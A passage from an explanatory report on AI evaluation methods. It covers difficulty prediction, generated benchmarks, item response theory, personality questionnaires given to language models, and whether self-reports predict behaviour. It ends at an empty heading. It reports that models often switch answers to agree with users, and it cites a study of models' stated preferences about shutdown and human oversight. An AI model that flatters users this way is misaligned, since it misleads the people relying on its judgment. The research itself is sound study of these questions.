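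Krsteski and Meyer (2026) argue in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* that AUC makes such predictions look better than they are. Knowing which agents are strong is enough to raise the AUC, even if the predicted difficulties are worthless. In their data, giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715, and giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced 0.806.

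The objection applies to the absolute figures but not to the improvement over the baseline. Ge and colleagues' baseline also treats all new tasks as equally hard, and it scores 0.718 on SWE-bench Verified. The increase to 0.841 must therefore come from information about the tasks.

Krsteski and Meyer used a stricter measure, the rank correlation between predicted and observed difficulty within a benchmark, on data from 497 agents and 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason about each task, measured how uncertain smaller models were about each next word of that reasoning, and combined this with other features in a formula that predicts difficulty. The correlation was 0.399 when the formula was fitted on other tasks from the same benchmark and 0.225 when the benchmark was new. Task description length alone gave about 0.1. The formula also put two tasks from the same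 benchmark in the right order 68% of the time when it was fitted on other tasks from that benchmark and 60% when the benchmark was new, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is enough to help a designer choose which candidate tasks to try first, but not to replace calibration. Neither study shows that the features can predict the overall difficulty of a new benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer removed differences in overall difficulty between benchmarks before making their predictions, and AUC within one benchmark doesn't change if every predicted difficulty is shifted by the same amount. If the predictions were all one unit too high, every agent's estimated ability would also be one unit too high, so designers still need anchors or shared test-takers to fix the scale.

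A large gap between predicted and observed difficulty may also reveal a faulty task. Krsteski and Meyer looked at two tasks that OpenAI had already criticized. One lacked necessary information and was much harder than predicted, with a 9% success rate. The other showed signs of contamination and was easier than predicted. These cases illustrate the idea but don't show how often it would wrongly flag sound tasks.

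### Tasks that language models write for each other

Some researchers generate new tasks during the test. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses three language models to write short puzzles about faulty texts. A typical puzzle is to find the sentence in a paragraph that contradicts the others or is off topic.

A "teacher" model writes an easy puzzle, and an "orchestrator" model checks that it is clear, coherent, fair and of the right type. The teacher revises any puzzle that fails the check. A "student" model then tries to solve the puzzle. If the student fails, the puzzle enters the benchmark. If the student solves it, the teacher writes a harder version, which the orchestrator also checks. The process also ends after a set number of rounds, or when the teacher can't produce a valid harder version. In either case, the last valid puzzle enters the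 benchmark.

The team built four sets of 700 puzzles, using a single model in all three roles for each set, and tested 12 models on them. They report that accuracy fell by about 37.3 percentage points between the first and final versions, but in their results table the average drop is about 28 points, from 77% to 49%. The larger figure may be a relative drop, since 28 is about 36% of 77.

GPT-4o solved 72% of the final puzzles in the set that used it as the student, so most of those puzzles are not reliably beyond its ability. It had either solved them before the process ended or failed them only on some attempts.

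To test the orchestrator, Yoa and colleagues generated another set of puzzles without it and had four models review both sets. GPT-4o approved 38% of the unchecked puzzles and 87% of the checked ones. The tested models also scored 4 to 8 points higher on the checked set, which suggests that flawed questions had caused some of the failures on the unchecked set. But the reviewers disagreed widely, with Gemini 2.0 Flash approving 99% of the same unchecked puzzles. GPT-4o had also written the puzzles and done the checking. Human reviewers, or puzzles with faults planted in advance, would give a better estimate of how many flawed puzzles the orchestrator misses.

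Scores from different puzzle sets aren't directly comparable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 73% of the puzzles that GPT-4o generated and 47% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The same 12 models attempted all four sets, so their results could link the sets to one scale. A protocol that generates new items for every test would need a link like this, or its users couldn't tell whether agents had improved or the items had become easier.

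### Few test-takers and several skills

Item response theory developed around exams that thousands of people take, but a benchmark may have 500 tasks and results from only 100 agents, many of them closely related. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon et al., 2026) reports simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. Traditional estimation methods could be too slow for large benchmarks, while faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread.

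The problem is worse for statistical models that estimate more than difficulty. A common extension of the Rasch model gives each item a discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Testers prefer items with high discrimination, but with few test-takers, some items' estimates are high only by chance. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, split a group of AI models in half and selected the 25 most discriminating items in one half. On the safety benchmark AdvBench, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. Adding statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward the average raised this to 68%.

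A single ability estimate can also combine several skills. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated abilities on eight safety benchmarks and found that one common factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so in a single safety score, one tendency would have to count as an improvement and the other as a decline.

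Coding looks more uniform, at least on SWE-bench Verified. When Liu and colleagues compared pairs of leading agents, the stronger one typically solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved, compared with about 77% expected from random overlap. A single scale describes such data fairly well, but an adaptive test could still misplace an agent with an unusual strength if it never reached the tasks that reveal that strength.

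The results of an adaptive test also depend on which models are used to calibrate it. Liu and colleagues found that SWE-bench Verified carries 2.3 times as much information about a middling agent as about one in the top ten. Tasks that all or none of the top ten solved had higher average discrimination than the tasks that separated them (2.52 against 1.82), because they distinguish the weak agents of 2023 from the strong ones of 2025. An adaptive test calibrated on that whole history could therefore select tasks that are useless for comparing new agents, and even a well-calibrated test can't make up for a shortage of hard tasks.

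Finally, adaptive tests reuse their best items often, which makes a leak more likely and more damaging. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the standard remedy, a cap on how often the test may show any one item. The cap reduces precision somewhat, because the program sometimes has to use its second-best item.

### Whether model and scaffold abilities add

Adding the two abilities assumes that a good scaffold helps every model by the same amount on the log-odds scale. Ge and colleagues conclude that this holds without special terms for particular pairings. They compared eight ways of combining the abilities. The sum reached an AUC of 0.939, but using only the larger or only the smaller of the two reached 0.937. AUC barely distinguishes these rules, so it can't show that addition is the right one.

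Liu and colleagues analyzed public SWE-bench results and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested nine cases in which two models had each run with the same two scaffolds, and in six of them the advantage of one scaffold over the other depended significantly on the model. A scaffold from the software company EPAM beat the Agentless scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o, a swing of 75.5 tasks.

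That reversal may instead come from differences between submissions with the same scaffold and model labels. EPAM's three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, a range of 116. Either the scaffold evidently changed between submissions, or its results varied a great deal between runs. The significance tests account for the choice of tasks but not for this variation. Liu and colleagues also report that adding a scaffold effect to a model effect explains 98.9% of the variation among 20 pairings. That is also weak evidence that the effects simply add, because a formula with 10 scaffolds and 7 models has 16 adjustable numbers to fit 20 results.

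In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut estimates how much the model, the scaffold, and their particular pairing each contribute to differences in ability. Across all 166 runs, 93 of the 111 models appear with only one scaffold, so the effects of model and scaffold cannot be reliably separated. The table therefore uses only the SWE-bench runs whose models and scaffolds each appear in several combinations, and all Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs, where such combinations are common.

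| Source of differences in ability | SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 143 runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model | 81% | 88% |
| Scaffold | 14% | 8% |
| Particular pairing | 5% | 4% |

The effects of model and scaffold do not simply add up on either benchmark, since removing the term for specific model-scaffold pairings makes the fit significantly worse. But the term is small, and part of it reflects unlabeled version changes and luck rather than a real match between model and scaffold. It is also sensitive to bad data. Bulut excluded two runs whose files wrongly marked most or all tasks as failures, and including them would have increased the pairing variance more than fivefold.

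Knowing the scaffold has a modest practical benefit. For SWE-bench pairings of model and scaffold that nobody had run, Bulut's predictions missed the score by 7.4 points on average, compared with 7.2 for an average of the same model's other runs. On Terminal-Bench, the errors were 4.1 and 4.9 points, respectively.

Even a small pairing term can change which of two similar models ranks higher. On SWE-bench Verified, the term has a standard deviation of 0.54 units. If all of that variation came from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, two models 0.5 units apart in ability would swap places in about a quarter of scaffolds, and two models 2 units apart would do so in less than 1%. Adding separate model and scaffold effects is therefore a reasonable approximation for comparing models across several years of progress, but a poor one for choosing between the two leading models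 at a given time. Both benchmarks also consist of technical work on a computer, and the pairing may matter more for other tasks. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's web-browsing results, different scaffolds suited different companies' models.

A company that has already chosen a scaffold doesn't need to assume that the contributions of model and scaffold add up. It can run each candidate model in that scaffold on 50 adaptively chosen tasks, for roughly a tenth of the cost of the full benchmark, and use the sum only as a starting estimate to correct with the results.

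## Personality inventories given to language models

Personality inventories consist of statements such as "I am the life of the party." These have no right answer, unlike coding tasks, where a program can check whether an agent's patch passes its tests. Psychologists interpret a person's answers by comparing them with those of many other people. Researchers now give the same inventories to language models to measure dispositions such as agreeableness or anxiety. A model's answers to questionnaire items about itself are called a self-report, and the scoring formula turns them into a number regardless of what process produced them.

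### How a model takes the test

Big Five inventories rate extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. The IPIP-NEO, a common one, has 300 statements. According to *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), each trait has 60 statements, some of them reverse-scored, so disagreeing with them raises the score.

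Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave this inventory to 18 models. Each prompt contained an instruction to answer as a briefly described person, for instance someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter, followed by a statement, such as "I value cooperation over competition", and a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). A program compared the probabilities the model gave to the five possible answers and recorded the most likely one, so the model didn't have to write a reply. Each statement had a separate prompt so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. By combining 50 biographies, five introductory phrases and five versions of the response scale, the team obtained 1,250 simulated respondents from each model.

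The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a clinical test with 567 statements to mark true or false. Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025), in *MindShift*, turned it into a text-completion exercise. The prompt describes a person in a few sentences, mentions that this person judged a certain statement true or false, and breaks off just before the answer, which the model fills in. A program then adds up the answers on 15 scales, including anxiety, depression and cynicism, and converts each raw score x to a T-score:

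$$T=50+10\times\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Clinicians calculate T-scores using the mean and standard deviation of a sample of people. Vasiliuk and colleagues instead used those of 41 language models, because the models' averages differed too much from human ones. A T-score of 65 for depression therefore means that a model scored 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for those models, and doesn't measure how it compares with people.

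### The case for using them

The MMPI results look good by the usual standards. Most models had an internal consistency of around 0.8, similar to that of people, which means their answers to items on the same scale tended to agree. Scores also moved as expected when the team added a trait to the persona. A strong depression prompt, for example, has the persona judge its own prospects and abilities negatively. In large instruction-tuned models, strong prompts like this raised the intended score 98% to 100% of the time, and opposite prompts lowered it 95% to 97%.

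The MMPI also has built-in checks for careless answering, which most inventories lack. One check detects people who answer "true" regardless of content, and it disqualified Falcon-7B Instruct, which agreed with 96% of the statements. Another counts inconsistent answers to pairs of related statements. Models that scored above the human cutoff of 80 on this check also had untrustworthy results on the other scales.

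Serapio-García and colleagues used a harder test, giving each model a second Big Five inventory. They checked whether the two scores for each trait, such as extraversion, correlated across the 1,250 simulated respondents (convergent validity). They also checked that each trait on one inventory correlated much less with the other four traits on the other (discriminant validity), and they required an average gap of at least 0.40 between the two kinds of correlation.

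| Model | Instruction-tuned | Correlation for the same trait | Gap to correlations with other traits |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PaLM 62B | No | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Yes | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 70B | No | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Yes | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The larger tuned models' personality scores also correlated with their answers to other questionnaires, much as human scores do. Higher agreeableness scores went with less reported aggression, and higher openness scores with more reported creativity. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, concludes that some models' scores are reliable and valid "under specific prompting configurations".

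In both studies, the differences between respondents came from the prompts. A novelist could fill in the MMPI for 100 characters and get consistent scales, the expected shifts and clean validity checks, but the scores wouldn't describe the novelist. The results are good evidence that large tuned models can play a described person coherently, but weak evidence about how a model behaves without such a description. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that their results depend on the same mechanisms as instruction-following and language understanding.

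### What Cronbach's alpha can and cannot show

The figure of 0.8 is Cronbach's alpha, the most common measure of internal consistency. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation r between pairs of items, it is

$$\alpha=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give a Cronbach's alpha of 3/(1 + 2.7), or about 0.81. Alpha rises with the number of items, even if they are only loosely related. A 60-item scale, the length used for each IPIP-NEO trait, reaches 0.80 with an average correlation of 0.0625.

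A high alpha shows that the answers share a source of variation, which in people may be a trait. A model with no lasting disposition could also produce a high alpha if its prompt happened to make it sound slightly more or less sociable in each run. The model identifies which ten statements concern sociability, including the reverse-scored ones, and its answers shift to match. If the prompt accounts for 30% of the variation in each answer and the rest is unrelated noise, any two items correlate at 0.3 and alpha is again 0.81. The shared variation then comes from the prompt and disappears when the prompt is removed.

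The MMPI's consistency checks can't detect this, because a model that recognizes what the statements are about will answer related ones alike. Answers can also be consistent because earlier ones stay in the prompt and the model tends to follow them, as Lin (2027) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs*. In a companion article, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) recommends a related statistic, McDonald's omega, which doesn't assume that every item reflects the trait equally well. Omega is a better estimate of consistency, but it can't identify the cause either, and Lin warns that unusually high consistency may be a sign of a problem.

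### Memorized items and flattering answers

Popular inventories are widely available online, so a model may have learned during training which statements belong together. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, included a scale that two of their models could not have seen. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale, a 42-item measure of traits such as sadism and entitlement, was published in December 2021, three months after the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended. The team collected about 400 sets of answers from each model and 365 from people. The human answers had enough shared variation for factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers, but neither model's answers did. Both models' answers to an older inventory, the HEXACO-60, had enough shared variation.

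Memorization would explain this contrast, but so would the content of the new scale. It includes statements such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt", which a model trained to be harmless might reject almost every time, leaving little variation to analyze. A new scale with milder statements would be a fairer test of memorization.

Training can also push models toward socially desirable answers. If a model agrees with flattering statements more readily under some prompts than others, those statements will correlate because they are flattering, whatever traits they are supposed to measure. This raises Cronbach's alpha and makes the traits harder to tell apart.

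In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models without assigning a persona and reduced each questionnaire to one score. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in those scores, and it appeared in questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness, emotion regulation and general personality. To interpret the dimension, the researchers had three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rate several hundred items. Models at one end of the dimension agreed more with statements about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones, and the association with desirability was stronger.

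Together, the six properties that the students rated explained only 22.1% of the differences in how closely items tracked the dimension. Reducing each questionnaire to one score may also exaggerate the overlap, since an inventory like HEXACO measures six traits. Still, someone reading personality profiles of models could easily mistake one difference in answering style for many differences in character. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 on the dimension and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3, so the two would look very different on many questionnaires at once.

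### Refusals, wording and language

Some models decline to answer personality questions or insist on being neutral. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave human scales directly to six models, and only 70.12% of the answers were valid. Researchers must then decide what to do with the rest. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) counted refusals as "neutral", which pulls scores toward the middle. Serapio-García and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the allowed answers, so their method could not record refusals. Both methods hide a model's refusal to claim a personality, which may be among the more informative things it does on such a test.

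Small changes in presentation also affect the results. Lin describes studies in which a model's personality profile changed when the answer options had letters instead of numbers, or when the scale was reversed. Vasiliuk and colleagues report that 90% to 95% of responses stayed the same across similar prompts. On a test with 567 statements, that means roughly 28 to 57 answers changed.

Xie and colleagues also ran the scales in seven other languages. On 43 of 112 subscales, scores differed from the English ones by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum. They translated the scales by machine and checked only a sample by hand, so part of the difference may come from the translations.

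Some models tend to agree even with contradictory statements, such as "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Reverse scoring can make this tendency look like a balanced personality. A model that answers 4 to every statement on a five-point scale scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, so it averages 3 if there are equal numbers of each. Sühr and colleagues note that average human scores on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample. An average in the human range is therefore poor evidence of a humanlike personality.

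### Whether the scale works the same way in models and people

Comparing a model's score with a person's requires measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two groups if members with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists usually check this with a model of each item:

$$X_i=\alpha_i+\lambda_i\,\xi+\varepsilon_i$$

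Here X_i is the answer to item i, ξ is the trait, α_i is the item's baseline (unrelated to Cronbach's alpha) and ε_i is noise. The loading λ_i measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait. If the loadings differ between groups, the items don't measure the same thing in both. If only the baselines differ, the items may measure the same trait, but the groups' averages aren't comparable.

Sühr and colleagues give an example from the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five inventory. The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" should reflect openness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on openness was 0.60, so openness explained 36% of the variation in answers (0.60 squared). In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so openness explained only about 6%, and the item was almost as closely related to neuroticism (0.24).

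Peereboom and colleagues compared whole inventories and reached a similar result. The expected six-trait structure of the HEXACO-60 fitted the human answers only moderately well. The analysis gave impossible values for GPT-3.5 Turbo and found no solution for GPT-4. When the team looked for other structures, the items mostly grouped by trait in the human answers but not in the models' answers.

Both studies ran the same model many times without personas, so the differences between runs were mostly random. There is no obvious reason for random variation to follow the Big Five. Some items didn't vary at all, and Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 of the 60. Studies with personas provide more variation, but Sühr and colleagues report that invariance also failed in their earlier persona experiments.

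The disagreement with Serapio-García and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. Two inventories can rank simulated respondents similarly on extraversion even if individual items work differently than they do in people. But the claim that a model is "more agreeable than the average person" requires measurement invariance between models and people, which none of these studies has shown.

### How much of a preference belongs to the instrument

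In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) measured how much question format affects the preferences models report, rather than their personality traits. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, losing memory between conversations and human oversight. The study used five instruments, each with a different way of asking, and repeated every combination five times.

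One instrument has the model choose between two outcomes, and another has it predict which it would choose. Two more offer the model points for accepting an outcome and raise the outcome's intensity, in numbers or in words, until the model stops accepting. In the last, the model gives an exchange rate between outcomes.

Hung used generalizability theory, the method that separates the effects of models and scaffolds on agent benchmarks, to divide up the variation. The part of a model's preferences that stayed the same across instruments had a variance of 0.0279. The part that changed with the instrument had a variance of 0.1963. The instrument-dependent share is

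$$\frac{0.1963}{0.1963+0.0279}\approx 0.876$$

How the tester asked accounted for 87.6% of the differences between models' preferences. Some of this could come from imprecise estimates, so Hung ran the same analysis on 200 simulated datasets in which the instrument had no effect. In those datasets, the share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

With all five instruments and five repeats, a model's preference profile had a reliability of 0.35. Doubling the repeats would raise it only to 0.38, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments. Attitudes to human oversight were fairly stable, with a reliability of 0.89, but the study found no stable differences between models on deletion of the model's weights, loss of memory or the freedom to leave a distressing conversation.

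The final analysis covers only five of the eight models, because the other three had too many missing or unusable answers. One of the three was Claude, which refused 18.4% of the questions. The figure of 38 is rough, since it assumes new instruments would resemble this set. The main result is more robust, because the instrument-dependent share stayed between 78% and 93% when any one instrument or model was left out.

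Serapio-García and colleagues' correlations of up to 0.90 came from two inventories that both ask for ratings of short self-descriptions, so they may show agreement that a different kind of test wouldn't share. In Hung's comparison of the instruments, choosing and predicting a choice gave almost identical rankings of the outcomes, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two intensity scales correlated at 0.86. But the choices had no clear relationship with either intensity scale (0.01 and −0.29).

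The instruments might also measure different things, since a model's choices and the prices it names need not match even in principle. In that case, some of the disagreement isn't error, but anyone who claims that a model "prefers" something still has to state how the tester asked.

### Validate, redefine or abandon

One response is to keep the human scales and validate them again for models. Human scales are useful here because psychologists have already worked out what the scores should and shouldn't be related to, so researchers can tell when a scale fails. The scales did fail with the untuned models in Serapio-García and colleagues' study. A newly invented scale comes with no such predictions. Researchers who use models to simulate human survey respondents also have to revalidate the scales, because the purpose of the simulation is to compare models with people. Lin's workflow requires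 evidence of invariance before researchers compare the averages of the two.

In a dual-validity framework from June 2025, Lin proposes redefining the construct for machines. The framework covers both what a score means and whether an experiment supports the conclusions drawn from it. The best reason for redefinition is that many items presuppose things nobody has established for language models. An item about worrying over the future, for instance, assumes a self that persists and can come to harm. Conscientiousness in a model could mean following instructions carefully and organizing work systematically, which a tester can observe, but it can't mean self-discipline. Lin would label such a measure "response-organization tendency" and use the human word only after showing that the human and model measurements are equivalent. New items should present situations and choices instead of self-descriptions,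 and should avoid the wording of published scales. Lin cites early work in which measures of this kind recovered more sensible structures than questionnaires did.

Sühr and colleagues want to stop using human tests to measure models' traits and develop new tests instead. Human inventories pick out the ways in which people differ, and models may differ in other ways. Plisiecki and colleagues found evidence of this, since the models they tested differed in how readily they claimed to have experiences, which none of the questionnaires in the study was designed to measure. But a new test would have to be calibrated on a representative sample from a defined population, and Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody knows what that would be for models. Thousands of models are available, but many derive from the same few originals, and new ones soon replace them. It also isn't settled whether one model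 counts as an individual or as a population.

In practice, the last two proposals would often lead to similar tests, although Lin starts from a human concept and keeps what still makes sense, while Sühr and colleagues start from the differences between models. For someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, either approach is more useful than a revalidated human scale. A retailer, for example, needs to know whether its customer-service agent will check the amount before issuing a refund. A questionnaire score showing that the agent is more conscientious than the average person helps only if it predicts that behavior.

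## Whether a model's self-report predicts its behavior

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's questionnaire answers predict its behavior. It covered 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Llama model with 405 billion. Each model filled in a Big Five personality inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control in pursuit of a goal), then did four tasks adapted from experiments on people.

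| Task | What the model does | What the testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, when some win points and others lose them | Number of cards |
| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, then answers again after a user takes the opposite view | Share of answers that switch |
| Honesty | Answers a factual question and rates its confidence, then rates it again on seeing the answer | Whether confidence matches accuracy, and whether the two ratings agree |
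| Implicit bias | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | How far the choices follow stereotypes |

Instruction-tuned models gave steadier answers to the questionnaires than their base models did, and their self-regulation scores rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, as people's do. But only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behavior on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists have found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

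A rate of 24% is more than false positives alone should produce, so the answers may carry some information about particular models. That information is hard to use, because a tester who doesn't know whether agreeableness makes a given model more or less sycophantic has to measure the sycophancy to find out, and then no longer needs the questionnaire. Only the largest Qwen model had links that matched the directions found in humans clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

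Han and colleagues also tried to change the models' personalities with prompts describing a character as, for example, "agreeable, supportive, compassionate". The prompts greatly changed how the models described themselves but barely changed how they behaved. The researchers fitted a formula that estimates from a model's scores whether it had received such a prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it had by roughly 37 to 81, depending on the prompt's wording. The same increase in sycophantic behavior multiplied those odds by 0.95 to 1.38.

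### Asking about a specific act

These results have at least two explanations. Models may not act in line with what they write about themselves, or the Big Five may be the wrong instrument. Even in people, broad traits predict specific acts poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.2. In a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the same team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations by adding a questionnaire with a better record of predicting behavior.

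That questionnaire comes from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to the theory, people form an intention to do something based on whether they think it is a good idea (attitude), feel others expect it (subjective norm) and believe they can do it (perceived behavioral control). The intention then leads to the act. Each questionnaire item names the act, its target, the setting and the time.

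A Big Five item might have a model rate how well "does a thorough job" describes it. An intention item for the card game has the model rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly it intends to stick to a loss-averse strategy for the next 20 rounds. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behavior at about 0.47, which means they account for about 22% of the variation in behavior, compared with about 4% for broad traits.

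### The experiment

Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, on the same four tasks. They varied three things:

- **The questionnaire.** Models answered either the Big Five inventory or the items about a specific act.
- **The conversation.** The task either followed the questionnaire in a shared conversation or took place in a separate one, where the model couldn't see its earlier answers.
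- **The identity.** In one version, the team varied only the temperature, the random seed and a short generic instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant", for 27 combinations. In the other, it gave the model one of 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower or a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians.

For each task, the items about a specific act came in two versions, each built around a different policy. For sycophancy, one version was about using independent judgment and the other was about deferring to the user when uncertain. The team scored how closely the model's behavior matched the policy in the questions. Without personas, 27 combinations and two policies give 54 pairs of scores per model and task, and the team calculated the correlation across those pairs. The prompts did not tell the model to act on its answers.

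The table gives the average correlations between self-report and behavior. It uses attitude for honesty and intention for the other tasks.

| Task | Shared conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

### Results in a shared conversation

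The theory covers deliberate acts, so the team expected it to work for the first three tasks and included implicit bias as a control. Across those three, the shared-conversation correlation averaged 0.40, close to the human figure for intentions. The correlation for the Big Five was no higher than 0.07 on any of them. The team tested 88 combinations of model, task and trait across all four tasks. Three were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the expected direction.

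The correlation between self-report and behavior varied widely across models. Averaged over all four tasks, it was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On honesty, Sonnet's correlation was −0.73, so the more it favored a policy, the less it tended to follow it.

The contrast between the two questionnaires is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because much of the correlation comes from the difference between the two policies. Suppose that switching policies shifts both a model's ratings and its behavior score by two standard deviations, and that all other variation is noise. The 54 pairs then form two clusters and correlate at 0.5, even though the ratings predict nothing within each cluster. The team's plots show such clusters for honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias. The Big Five inventory mentions no policy, so this effect can't raise its correlation. Kocielnik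 and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and defend it by saying that naming the act is what they wanted to test.

They also ran a check that removes the step. For each combination of settings, they subtracted the results under one policy from those under the other and correlated the differences. The correlation for sycophancy fell to −0.02, while the correlation for risk-taking rose from 0.22 to 0.46. The check doesn't work for honesty because its two policies, reporting calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable, aren't opposites. Risk-taking therefore offers the best evidence that a model's stated intention predicts what it does next, even though it has the lowest correlation of the three in the table.

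The 0.47 for people and the 0.40 for models should also be compared with care, because the first comes from comparing different people and the second from comparing runs of the same model. Someone choosing between models needs to know whether the one with the stronger stated intention also behaves accordingly. The six standardized effects for that comparison on the three deliberate tasks ranged from 0.13 to 0.38, and with only 11 models, just one was statistically significant.

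### When the questionnaire is out of view

If a model's self-reports correlate with its behavior within one conversation, the cause may be a stable tendency from training that shapes both. Or the questions may prime the model, because their text about independent judgment is still in the prompt when the dilemmas arrive, and the model responds consistently with it. Using separate conversations for the questions and the dilemmas removes this priming, so any remaining correlation is better evidence of a stable tendency.

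For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models' questionnaire answers were fairly consistent between the two kinds of conversation (a correlation of 0.59), but their behavior on the dilemmas was not (−0.02). In Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, behavior almost completely reversed, with correlations around −0.9.

The averages show how strongly a questionnaire can affect the behavior it is supposed to predict.

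| What came before the task | Answers switched to match the user | Cards turned over |
|---|---:|---:|
| No questionnaire | 55% | 8.9 |
| Big Five inventory | 17% | 13.2 |
| Items on independent judgment, or on a loss-averse strategy | 0% | 8.1 |
| Items on deferring to the user, or on a gain-seeking strategy | 43% | 18.9 |

When given the dilemmas alone, these models gave in to the user more than half the time. A tester who first asked about independent judgment in the same conversation would conclude that they never give in. Even starting with the Big Five inventory, which mentions neither dilemmas nor users' opinions, cut the rate by more than two-thirds.

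Only the separate-conversation test resembles deployment, because customers don't give an agent a questionnaire before asking for a refund. These results suggest that a company might reduce sycophancy by keeping a statement about independent judgment in the agent's prompt. That statement would be an instruction rather than a self-report, and the company would still have to test whether it worked.

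Honesty had the highest correlation, at 0.53, but three models account for most of that. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.86 to 0.97, while seven others were at 0.15 or below. Even the high correlations may reflect only that each model's stated preference matches the policy it already follows by default, which would amount to one correct prediction per model rather than 54.

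The correlation for implicit bias stayed negative. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a bias leave it in place or make it stronger. A simpler possibility is that models endorse unbiased sorting more than fast, intuitive sorting, then follow stereotypes whichever one they were asked about. That would produce a negative correlation without any effort at suppression. It is also consistent with the models' nearly identical behavior on this task in shared and separate conversations (0.98). Under either explanation, a model's stated intention to be unbiased is not a reason to expect unbiased behavior.

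Averaged over all four tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations: Llama 3.3 70B at 0.66 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.65. Five went from positive to negative. Qwen3 235B fell furthest, from 0.72 to −0.14, and DeepSeek V3.1 went from 0.33 to −0.29. A tester could not have used the shared-conversation results to decide which models to trust, since Qwen3 235B had the second-highest correlation there and Llama 3.3 70B only the fourth.

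Priming is also a problem for studies that use only questionnaires. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, report that four older models have predictive validity on a survey about Amazon's product recommendations. GPT-4o's ratings of how useful and easy to use the recommendations were explained 44% of the variation in its stated intention to keep buying from Amazon, compared with 60% for people. But this intention was also a questionnaire answer, and the study didn't measure actual purchases. Each prompt also contained the model's previous answers, starting with one the researchers picked at random, so the model may simply have stayed consistent with them.

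### What personas change

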